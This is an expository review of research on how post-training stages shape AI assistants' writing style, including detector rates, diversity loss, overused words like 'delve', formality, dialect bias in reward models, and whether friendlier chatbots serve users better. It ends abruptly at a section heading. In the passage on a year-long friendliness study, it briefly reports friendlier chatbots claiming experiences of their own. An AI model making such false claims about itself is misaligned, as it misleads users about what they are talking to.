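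One solution is to give every checkpoint the same plain text to continue, although people don't normally use assistants that way. Another is to show the base model a few example answers, but it will then copy their style. Some researchers leave the base model out and compare only the later checkpoints, which all answer ordinary questions. This comparison is fairer, but it can't show how much SFT changed the style.

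### The same openings, continued by both kinds of model

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) prompted models with the openings of human-written texts rather than with questions. Base models and their post-trained versions continued abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so length can't explain a difference in style. They also filtered out broken text from the base models.

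To measure style, the researchers used AI detectors, which are programs designed to identify machine-written text. Machines wrote both sets of continuations, so a detector that flags only one set is picking up a difference in style. Pangram, the most reliable detector in the study, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Only Fast-DetectGPT did not show this pattern, and it also tended to flag human writing.

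If these detectors learned mainly from assistants' writing, they would recognise an assistant more easily than a base model. Anand and colleagues' other measure doesn't have this problem. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting at that word that also occurs in a huge collection of writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'.

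The two kinds of model got slightly different prompts because the post-trained ones received the openings in their usual chat format. The researchers repeated the test on three pairs of models, using identical plain text for both models in each pair. Pangram or a similar detector could not have been reacting to the chat format in this test, but the detection rate was still 31, 51 and 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained models. The prompt format explains some of the original gap, but post-training clearly changed the style.

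These results don't separate the stages of post-training. Anand and colleagues also removed one component of the models' internal activity as they wrote, which made most post-trained models' texts harder to detect as AI-written. They tried this at each stage too. For Tülu 3, it lowered Pangram's detection rate by an average of 43 points after SFT, but only 3 after DPO and 6 after RLVR. They conclude that SFT introduces the most stable part of the style.

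However, these numbers measure how much of the style the experiment could remove, which may differ from how much each stage added. Pangram still flagged about 93% of the final Tülu model's texts after the removal, so the style remained and had perhaps become harder to remove. For OLMo 3, the removal made texts slightly easier to detect after SFT and slightly harder after the later stages. This part of the study is weak evidence that SFT matters most.

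### Most of the change comes with SFT

Better evidence comes from Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, who had every checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B and Zephyr 7B write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. All checkpoints got the same plain prompt format. A different language model then read the stories, and the researchers measured how well it could predict them:

surprise = average of −ln P(next token, given the prompt and the story so far)

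The reader was always the base model of the other family, so it shared no training with the writer. For Zephyr, surprise fell from 2.11 at the base stage to 1.58 after SFT, so the typical probability the reader gave to the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. DPO left surprise almost unchanged, at 1.60. For OLMo 2, surprise fell less, by 9% after SFT, and then stayed 7–8% below the base model's. In both families, the stories became more predictable at SFT but not at later stages.

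Fortier and colleagues found something similar in answers to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 questions from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models of two sizes. After SFT, most answers to the same question already read like paraphrases of one another. DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more alike, although bold type and other formatting became more common by the end.

SFT may not have created this sameness, since Llama's base model also repeatedly used the river metaphor when the prompt sounded like an assistant. To find out what SFT adds, Fortier and colleagues trained that base model on LIMA's examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the training examples were about time, nostalgia, doubt or language, but the trained model still tended to use the same metaphor for each.

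The researchers then added one more training example per topic. When the example used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors. When it used an absurd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it. The model started using the sandwich comparison only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example.

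This result fits the idea that SFT mostly strengthens tendencies a base model already has. But the experiment covered only one task, and choosing a metaphor has more to do with content than tone. Real SFT datasets are also far less subtle. A model trained on thousands of answers that begin with "Certainly!" can learn that opening even if its base model rarely used it.

### What DPO adds

Nik Khah and Bahreini also looked for habits specific to one family of models. For each family, they measured how unpredictable a story was to the final model and subtracted how unpredictable it was to the base model. A negative result means the story is more predictable to the final model, and so closer to the style the family ended up with.

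| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo 2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| SFT | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| DPO | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Final, after RLVR | −0.58 | (no such stage) |

On this measure, DPO changed the style of both families considerably, even though it had not made the stories more predictable to an outside model. RLVR added almost no further change. The measure exaggerates the difference between the base and final stages because a model predicts its own writing well. But neither of the two models that scored OLMo 2's SFT and DPO stories wrote them, and the two sets of stories still differ clearly.

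Some of the change is a general chatbot style, since mostly the same stories were familiar to the other family's final model. When the researchers subtracted this shared part, most of OLMo 2's change remained, as did a little under half of Zephyr's. Post-training therefore seems to give a model both a style shared with other chatbots and a style of its own.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared OLMo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B at each training stage. They used 25 measures, including the use of headings and lists, stock openings such as "That's a great question" and stock closings such as "I hope this helps". Many differences between the two models became pronounced at SFT. By the end of RLVR, the models differed even more in their headings, openings and closings, but less in how densely they used lists. Differences in vocabulary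 variety grew at DPO, then shrank at RLVR.

Meanwhile, the two models' answers became more similar in content. Qiu and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average distance between the models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine tenths of the drop happened during DPO. The same institute made both models and may have used similar preference data, so two unrelated assistants might not converge as much.

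Embedding similarity reflects meaning better than form, so the falling distance is not a sign that the models' styles were merging. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated moderately with the ratings for meaning (0.417), but its correlation with the ratings for form was only 0.140 and not statistically significant. The ratings for form depended much more on things like lists and length.

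The researchers also compared 18 finished models, using a score that puts all their measures on one scale:

N = (distance between random answers − distance between models) / (distance between random answers − distance within a model)

N is 1 if answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no more alike than randomly chosen answers. N was 0.905 for embeddings but only 0.115 for stock openings. When two answers to the same question came from the same model, only one of them began with a stock phrase 7% of the time, compared with 32% when they came from different models. For random pairs the figure was 36%.

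Only some models, then, use the friendly opening that many people associate with assistants. A developer could probably remove it without changing much else, and judging from the checkpoints, changing the SFT examples would be a good first step.

A style learned in SFT may be hard to remove later. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked behaviours that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting which would grow. They suspect that features of the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO data would help explain the difference, as the theory of preference tuning implies.

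### Different data, different timing

The Allen Institute has trained OLMo 3 7B in several ways from the same base model, so researchers can check whether SFT always has the largest effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three of these versions on 15 kinds of task. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

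For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. For Think, they counted only the final answer, not the reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity was left after each stage.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no such stage) | (no such stage) | 93% |

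Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during SFT, which used about 2.3 million examples written by just two models, one of them DeepSeek-R1. Instruct lost a lot of diversity during DPO as well. Both were trained with the same methods, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, mainly the SFT data. After SFT, Think's answers were already about as uniform as those of both finished versions, so DPO had little diversity left to remove.

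The Allen Institute started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38%, rather than from the base model. The additional SFT, on examples from a wider range of sources, increased diversity to 62%. SFT doesn't have to make a model's answers more uniform, and its effect depends heavily on whose answers the model imitates.

Fortier and colleagues found that DPO had only a small effect on OLMo 3's Instruct models, while Karouzos and colleagues found a substantial one. The tasks may explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced Instruct's diversity most in summaries and in reasoning about code, whereas Fortier and colleagues used open-ended questions to which models were already known to give similar answers.

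RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically make a model repetitive. But the model was rewarded for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, not for good writing. In creative writing it kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, and judges liked its stories no better than the base model's. A reward based on people's preferences could have had a very different effect.

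Diversity is also only loosely related to tone, and a model could in principle lose a lot of it without sounding any friendlier or more formal. Think's stories became much more alike in meaning, but their wording became more varied. Some of the lost diversity also consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, narrowing among the correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the loss.

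### A habit that most open models don't have

Many readers see "it's not X, it's Y" as a sign of AI writing. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in *Not X, but When*. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and to 12 checkpoints from five open model families, and counted how often the phrase appeared per 10,000 Chinese characters.

| Source | Uses per 10,000 characters |
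|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.94 |
| Commercial models | 2.38 to 8.68 |
| Open checkpoints | 0 to 1.41 (ten of the twelve below 0.5) |

The phrase was more common after SFT than in the base model in all five open families. It became still more common after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a DPO checkpoint. In their preference data, the preferred answers also contained the phrase more often than the rejected ones, by a relative 15% for Tülu 3 and 26% for OLMo 2.

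Peng and colleagues took answers in which the phrase was correct but unnecessary and reversed the order to "Y, not X". Three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Training with such a reward model could easily make the phrase more common, though the study didn't test this.

The evidence fits a gradual build-up over both stages, but it doesn't explain why commercial models use the phrase so much. Most of the open checkpoints used it less than people do, even after post-training. The open models were also small (about 7 or 8 billion parameters), and several were one or two years older than the commercial ones. The commercial habit may come from later training data, stronger or longer preference tuning, or something else the open checkpoints lack, so findings about OLMo and Tülu may not apply to the assistants most people use.

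### Could the questions be responsible?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that the recognisable style comes from the kind of writing people ask for, not from post-training. A base model learns from novels, forum posts, manuals and much else, but people mostly ask assistants to explain things. Explanatory writing has more headings and lists than other writing, so a model that imitates it perfectly will use far more of them than the average text does. Mahapatra calls this context shift.

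An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 2% of a model's pretraining text consists of explanatory articles with 20 headings per 10,000 words, and the rest has 0.1. The average across all the text is then about 0.5. A base model that accurately imitates those articles when asked for an explanation will use 20 headings per 10,000 words, which is 40 times the average, without any post-training.

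Mahapatra adds that some features reinforce themselves. Once a model has written one numbered point, it is very likely to write a second and stay in that format, whereas a semicolon has no such effect on the rest of the text.

Mahapatra tested whether post-training makes a difference by counting 24 features, including headings, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each model. Dividing each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large body of human writing gives a ratio, and the table shows the average of these ratios for four pairs of models.

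| Model | Base version | Post-trained version | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the style more extreme. The data don't support this conclusion. A p-value of 0.26 means that a difference at least this large would not be very surprising if post-training had no effect, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs and rose thirteenfold in one, and a test that can't distinguish a thirteenfold increase from chance can't rule out a smaller one.

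The test is so weak largely because a few rare features dominate the averages. OLMo's post-trained version used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human texts did, and headings account for more than four fifths of its average of 104.6. The human texts contained hardly any headings, so even one per thousand words or so produces an enormous ratio. "Delve into" causes a similar problem for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where a ratio of 178 corresponds to roughly one use in 9,400 tokens. Comparing medians or logarithms of the ratios would have been more informative.

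To show that two models are practically the same, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule it out. Nik Khah and Bahreini did something close to this on a different question, whether post-training makes models prefer predictable stories when they act as judges. They found no clear increase but reported that their data were still compatible with one of up to about 5 percentage points. Mahapatra does not report such a limit.

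The study has other weaknesses. The Mistral pair combines a base model from one release with a post-trained model from an earlier one. All 15 prompts ask for an essay on a topic such as remote work or climate change, so the study never varies the context, which is its proposed explanation. The 24 features also measure little of what makes a reply friendly. "Certainly" and "Absolutely" never began a sentence in any model's texts, which is unsurprising in essays but would be odd in a chat.

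Context shift is still a plausible explanation for part of the style, especially headings and lists. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average ratio than its post-trained version, so a base model can produce many supposed signs of AI writing when asked for an essay. But Anand and colleagues found a large difference between base and post-trained models when both continued the same news article or story, so context shift can't be the whole explanation.

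A better test would give both versions the same requests in several contexts, such as essays, casual chats and letters of complaint. If Mahapatra is right, both versions should change their style with the context in the same way. If the post-trained model writes headings and polite closings in a casual chat but the base model doesn't, post-training must have spread the style beyond its usual context.

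### Data and objective change together

Even a perfect comparison of checkpoints could not show why a stage changed the style. When a developer moves from SFT to DPO, the training objective and the data change together. If the model's answers become friendlier, this may be because DPO amplifies slight preferences or because the new examples are friendlier than the old ones.

The same problem affects the finding that most of the change happens during SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the SFT data for OLMo 3's Instruct version include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so some habits that appear in OLMo during SFT may have originated in OpenAI's rewards.

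The order of the stages matters too, because SFT comes first and has the most room to change the style. If a detector already flags nearly every text after SFT, DPO can't raise the rate much further, however strongly it affects the style. Developers also choose each stage's data with the previous checkpoint in mind, so one can't simply add up the stages' effects. None of these stage-by-stage comparisons includes RLHF with a reward model learned from human ratings, or a reward for users' thumbs-up, so they can't show how much such rewards contribute to the tone of a commercial assistant.

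Researchers could separate the effect of the data from that of the objective by starting training runs from the same SFT checkpoint. One run would use DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and another would use SFT on the preferred answers alone. If both models became equally friendly, the preferred answers would be enough to explain the change, but if only the DPO model did, the comparison with the rejected answers would be responsible. Peng and colleagues propose a related experiment for their Mandarin phrase. They would edit the preference pairs that contain it, keep everything else fixed and repeat the training several times to rule out chance.

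## Why do AI assistants so often sound formal?

Linguists can measure formality by counting grammatical features. Formal prose packs information into nouns, so "the council decided to expand the park" becomes "the council's decision on the expansion of the park". Nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "decision" and "expansion", are called nominalisations. Casual talk has fewer of them and more pronouns, especially "I" and "you".

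*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) counted 66 features of this kind. The researchers gave each model about 500 words from English texts in genres as different as academic articles and television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style and tone. They then compared the result with what the human author had written next. They tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

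The post-trained models used nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often as human writers, and present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often. GPT-4o used two such clauses in one sentence about a wrestler: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The base versions of Llama were much closer to human rates.

Reinhart and colleagues call this style noun-heavy and informationally dense, which is more accurate than "formal." GPT-4o used passives that don't name an agent, which are common in academic prose, about half as often as people did. It also used "tapestry," a word more suited to a novel than a report, in 23% of its texts.

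Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models. Instead of single features they used six scales that each combine many. One scale runs from involved writing, such as conversation, to informational writing, such as a report. Another runs from text that relies on a shared situation to text that spells out what it refers to. Most models moved towards the informational and explicit ends. For each scale, the score is

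average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts

A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a score of 40 means that the shift is easy to detect, not that it is 40 times the usual difference between two halves of a text. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors overall, but some post-trained models also matched them well on particular scales.

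### Formal but not cold

Assistants also make other people's writing more formal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o Mini. Compared with essays written without the model, those by people who relied heavily on it had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives.

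The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. A second experiment avoids this problem by having three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% in a general revision and by 31–56% even when told to make minimal edits. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

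In one example, Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar of a sentence arguing that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons". It changed these words to "benefits" and "drawbacks", dropped "perhaps", and accidentally reversed the comparison.

The revised essays were less personal, but in general and minimal revisions the models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. Grammar and emotional vocabulary can change separately, so an assistant can sound both formal and gushing.

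Current assistants also vary in formality. Moonshot asks for a conversational style in its rubrics for Kimi K2, and users of GPT-5.1 complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. Scientific American describes chatbots as having different idiolects, or individual ways of using language. *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, mentions a 2026 comparison in which GPT-4o's writing expressed more approval and admiration than human writing, while GPT-5's was emotionally flatter.

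The grammatical studies are also all limited because they had models continue or revise a text, while people usually ask an assistant questions. The results are good evidence that post-trained models drift towards dense prose even when the surrounding text is casual, but weaker evidence of how formal ordinary chat replies are.

### Pretraining text and example answers

AI assistants may sound formal because they learn from a great deal of formal writing. A simple version of this explanation is unlikely, because the base versions of Llama learned from the same pretraining text as the post-trained versions and still continued informal passages at roughly human rates.

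Mahapatra's context shift, in which a request for an explanation calls up an explanatory register, is harder to dismiss. One of Milička and colleagues' tests fits this idea. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a brief instruction to continue the text or the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in late 2023. With the long prompt, the model's style moved further from the human texts and was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the brief instruction. Telling the model that it was ChatGPT may have been enough to evoke a certain register. But the researchers also had to move the continuation instruction from before the text to after it, which may have contributed to the change.

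Example answers could have a more direct effect. *llm style* describes a 2025 experiment in which Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko trained models on a collection of tweets. This greatly reduced the grammatical differences between the models' tweets and human ones. Post-trained models can evidently learn a casual register from examples, so a formal register may reflect the examples that developers chose. LIMA's researchers, for instance, dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, which removed many pronouns from the training data.

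The comparisons of checkpoints also point to SFT, since most of the measured change in style comes at that stage. But they mostly measured how predictable or recognisable the text was, and nobody has yet counted nominalisations or pronouns after each stage. Reinhart and colleagues say they cannot narrow the cause down further than "instruction tuning", by which they mean post-training as a whole.

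### Why does ChatGPT "delve"?

Vocabulary is easier to trace than grammar. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They identified 21 such words that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts. One of them, "delves", rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

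The researchers listed several possible causes, including pretraining text, example answers, the model's architecture, the scientific setting and RLHF. They tested the first by checking whether the words were common in the kinds of text a model might have learned from. The table shows how often five of these words appear per million words of text.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | PubMed | Research papers on arXiv | Mostly news |
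|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 |

Most of the 21 words were far more common in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts than in any human collection. Human authors rarely used "delves" even in scientific abstracts, which also counts against context shift as an explanation for that word. However, "surpasses", "surpassing", "boasts" and "realm" were each more common in at least one human collection.

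The models' favourite words also changed quickly. GPT-4o-mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5 but "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that raters may have tired of some words, or that the study's method may have caused part of the difference.

They next compared how well the base and chat versions of Llama 2 predicted the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones. Prediction error was 35% lower in the chat version than in the base version for the human abstracts, and 46% lower for ChatGPT's. Post-training had made ChatGPT's writing more predictable to Llama. However, the chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, and the two sets of abstracts differed in much more than these 21 words.

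To study raters directly, the researchers recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none. After exclusions, they had 607 ratings of such pairs. Participants slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference was not significant. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had already heard that it was a sign of AI. ChatGPT had also been told to include particular words and sometimes had to force them in, which weakened the test. The researchers regard the result as inconclusive.

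### A small preference for AI words

Juzek and Ward's follow-up, which found the slight preference for AI-typical words, had a better design. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and post-trained ("Instruct") versions of Llama 3.2 3B and counted the words in the continuations. "Nuanced" was 8,342% more common in the Instruct version's text, "firstly" 4,794% and "underscore" 2,829%.

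The first figure is less precise than it looks. It comes from rates of 51.4 and 0.6 uses per million words, and each model wrote a little over two million words, so the Instruct version used "nuanced" about a hundred times and the base model about once. The increase is surely real, but one more use by the base model would have roughly halved the percentage. Some words are on the list because of chance features of the sample. For example, "radar" is there because several abstracts were about radar.

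To create pairs for raters, the researchers had Llama Instruct write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They gave each version a score:

score = sum, over all words in the version, of (percentage increase from Base to Instruct / 1,000)

One use of "nuanced" adds about 8.3 to this score, while a word that became 2% more common adds almost nothing. The experiment used 30 pairs of similar length whose highest and lowest scores were far apart, averaging 7.2 and 1.7. It excluded versions with any of the 21 words from the first study, so it did not test "delve".

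Researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 people for failing attention checks or answering too fast. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, raters preferred the version with more words associated with AI 52.4% of the time.

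Juzek and Ward report that this preference is highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs and all the ratings concerned the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for this, but its reported significance test compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%. The reported estimate of 0.524 and z-value of 33.2 imply a standard error of about 0.016. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split.

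If the preference is real, preference tuning could amplify it considerably. But SFT could also explain the overuse, since the Base and Instruct versions differ by both SFT and preference tuning. The paper argues that SFT isn't known to cause such overuse, but that is a weak reason to rule it out, because other measures of style change most during SFT.

Llama Instruct wrote both abstracts in each pair, so the comparison resembles real preference tuning but doesn't show that people prefer these words to plain human prose. The wording of the two abstracts may have differed in other ways too.

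The result for "nuanced", the word that had increased most, fits the theory especially poorly. People chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and it may be chance, or raters may have come to recognise the word as they had "delve".

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Juzek and Ward as concluding that preference tuning is the most likely origin of such words. Their experiments support the weaker claim that raters' taste may have contributed.

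### Did the annotators' English shape ChatGPT's?

In 2024, Alex Hern of *The Guardian* wrote a newsletter about how cheap, outsourced labour in Africa was shaping AI English. He suggested that ChatGPT may use "delve" because the word is more common in the English of the people who gave feedback on its answers, for example in Nigeria. Others have made similar suggestions about Kenya.

For this to be true, the word must be more common in those workers' English, they must have favoured it when they wrote or judged answers, and training must have passed that preference on. The first condition is the easiest to check. Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English.

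This is only weak evidence against the idea, because most of the national samples contain just a million words. "Delves" appears about 0.5 times per million words in Wikipedia. If it were three times as common in Nigerian English, a million-word sample would contain one or two examples, too few to distinguish from chance. A much larger regional collection could settle this step.

The rater studies don't settle whether raters' regional preferences explain these words. The Indian participants disliked "delve", and the study with mostly African participants excluded it. Neither study had a comparison group from elsewhere, such as Britain or the United States, so neither could have shown that a preference was regional. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations for their result. One is that models may be speeding up an ordinary change between generations, since raters tend to be young and most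 of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The other is that hurried raters may treat scholarly-sounding words as a sign of quality when they judge unfamiliar material.

OpenAI has not published annotation data showing which workers judged which answers, or how often they chose the one with "delve". Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, but their task was to help make ChatGPT less toxic, which is different from choosing the better of two helpful answers.

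Evidence from other languages further complicates the idea. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* reports that Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of them. A preference learned from English ratings could carry over into other languages, but a general liking for emphatic, scholarly prose would produce the same pattern without any regional origin.

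### Do reward models prefer standard English?

If African annotators' English had shaped the reward, one might expect reward models to score a range of Englishes well. Researchers have tested this mostly with African American English, which has its own grammar and is used by many speakers in both formal and casual settings. Dialect differs from formality, but a reward that penalises non-standard grammar would rule out some casual ways of writing.

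*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a pair of answers, in both their original wording and African American English. The translations were made using rules checked by speakers of the dialect. The models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often in the translated versions. All 17 also scored the mainstream wording higher on average, even when the user had written in African American English. A model trained on such rewards would learn to answer those users in a different dialect.

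The translations may exaggerate the bias, since speakers had rated similar ones only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might give text a lower score simply because it is odd. When the texts were written by people, mostly as tweets, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts had no prompts and hardly resembled an assistant's answers.

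Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems worded in dialect and in standard English, with the same answer attached. Eight gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the differences were small, and their direction changed with the type of problem. This experiment measures how the user's dialect affects the score, so it doesn't show which style of writing earns the assistant a higher one. Yang also had the models score single words as answers. Words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words found only in standard texts, such as "regardless".

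Together, the two studies don't show that reward models consistently prefer standard English. Pretraining gives it a clearer advantage. Yang also tested nine base models on the same problems in both dialects, and all nine assigned lower probability to the African American English versions, by an average of 0.56 in log-probability per token. Over a 20-token sentence, this adds up to 11.2, which makes the standard wording about 70,000 times as probable as the African American English wording.

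If the same gap held in an assistant's answers, preference tuning with β = 0.1 would make the two wordings equally likely only if the dialect wording's reward were about 1.1 higher. Raters would have to choose the dialect wording about 75% of the time, and many may not want to. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

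### Caution and compression

Developers also train assistants to avoid offence and error, and both kinds of caution can make a text more impersonal. The post-trained Llama models and GPT-4o used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. In the essay experiment, heavy use of the assistant increased the share of essays that took no side by about 69%. A writer who takes no side has less reason to write "I think", though the assistant may have stayed neutral because it had no information about the user's opinion.

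*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the grammar of newer post-trained models with that of base models from 2023. Each model wrote the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from a headline and the first three words. The newer models used fewer names, dates and measurements, and more modifiers, joined nouns and participial phrases such as "killing all on board". The researchers suggest that the newer models write this way because they are more careful not to state something false.

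This is plausible, because a model that has seen only a headline doesn't know the details and can invent them or fill the space with general phrases. But the older and newer models also differed in their training data and prompts, so we can't attribute the change to safety training alone.

Caution, in the sense of hedging, explains the formality less well. A study summarised in *llm style* compared ChatGPT's essays with those of Japanese students learning English and found that ChatGPT used more nominalisations but fewer words that express doubt or possibility. Reward models that penalise uncertainty would reduce hedging, regardless of what made the prose formal. Preferences for caution also depend on who is asked. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), two collections of human ratings favour polite answers and ethical caveats, but general votes from a chatbot arena do not.

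A reward can make prose denser even when nobody prefers dense prose. *llm style* reports that Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained Qwen2.5 with a penalty for length and found that it began to prefer some of the more compressed grammatical constructions. Nominalisations save words, since "after the committee's rejection of the proposal" is shorter than "after the committee had decided that it would reject the proposal". A developer who penalises long answers because users find them tiresome may therefore get an assistant that sounds more like a report.

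## Does a friendlier tone make answers more useful?

People can like an answer that teaches them nothing, or judge a wrong answer helpful. It is therefore worth measuring separately whether users like an answer, whether they judge it helpful, and whether it serves them, for example by being true or leading to a better decision. Preference tuning mostly reflects the first two, because raters judge answers on the spot, often without checking the facts and nearly always before the advice has had any effect.

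In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions by adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal activity. At one end, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and took an interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

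The friendlier versions scored 7.4 points higher than the colder ones for engagement and 5.4 points higher for likeability. They scored only 0.2 points higher for helpfulness (95% confidence interval about −1.9 to 2.3), so any real gain was small. Their lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, and people liked moderate friendliness better than the strongest level. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like a friendly tone over time.

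Participants with the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, but four weeks of use did not discernibly improve anyone's psychological or social health. The friendlier chatbots sometimes claimed to have had experiences of their own, which goes well beyond a sympathetic remark, so the results are weaker evidence about milder friendliness.

### The case for style

Lambert thinks that people who dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer" underrate style. A good retelling of known material can be a bestseller, as in Lambert's example of the book *Sapiens*, and how an answer presents information affects what a reader gets from it. Lambert attributes the Llama 3 chat models' very strong results on Chatbot Arena to their being more fun, succinct and clever than other models at the time. Lambert argues that RLHF would be worth something even if it only made models more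 fun.

This seems right but incomplete. A frightened patient who gives up on a stiff answer halfway through gets little benefit from its accuracy. But the style Lambert praises in Llama 3 is succinct, and he warns in the same essay about "chattiness", meaning long answers full of lists, emojis and markup. Longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Too much tuning for chat can also make a model worse at mathematics and coding. The developers of Olmo 3 passed over the checkpoints that scored highest on chat tests and chose one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

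Experiments are needed to test whether friendliness in particular makes answers more useful. Arena voters favour positive answers, but their votes don't measure accuracy.

### Five models retrained to sound warmer

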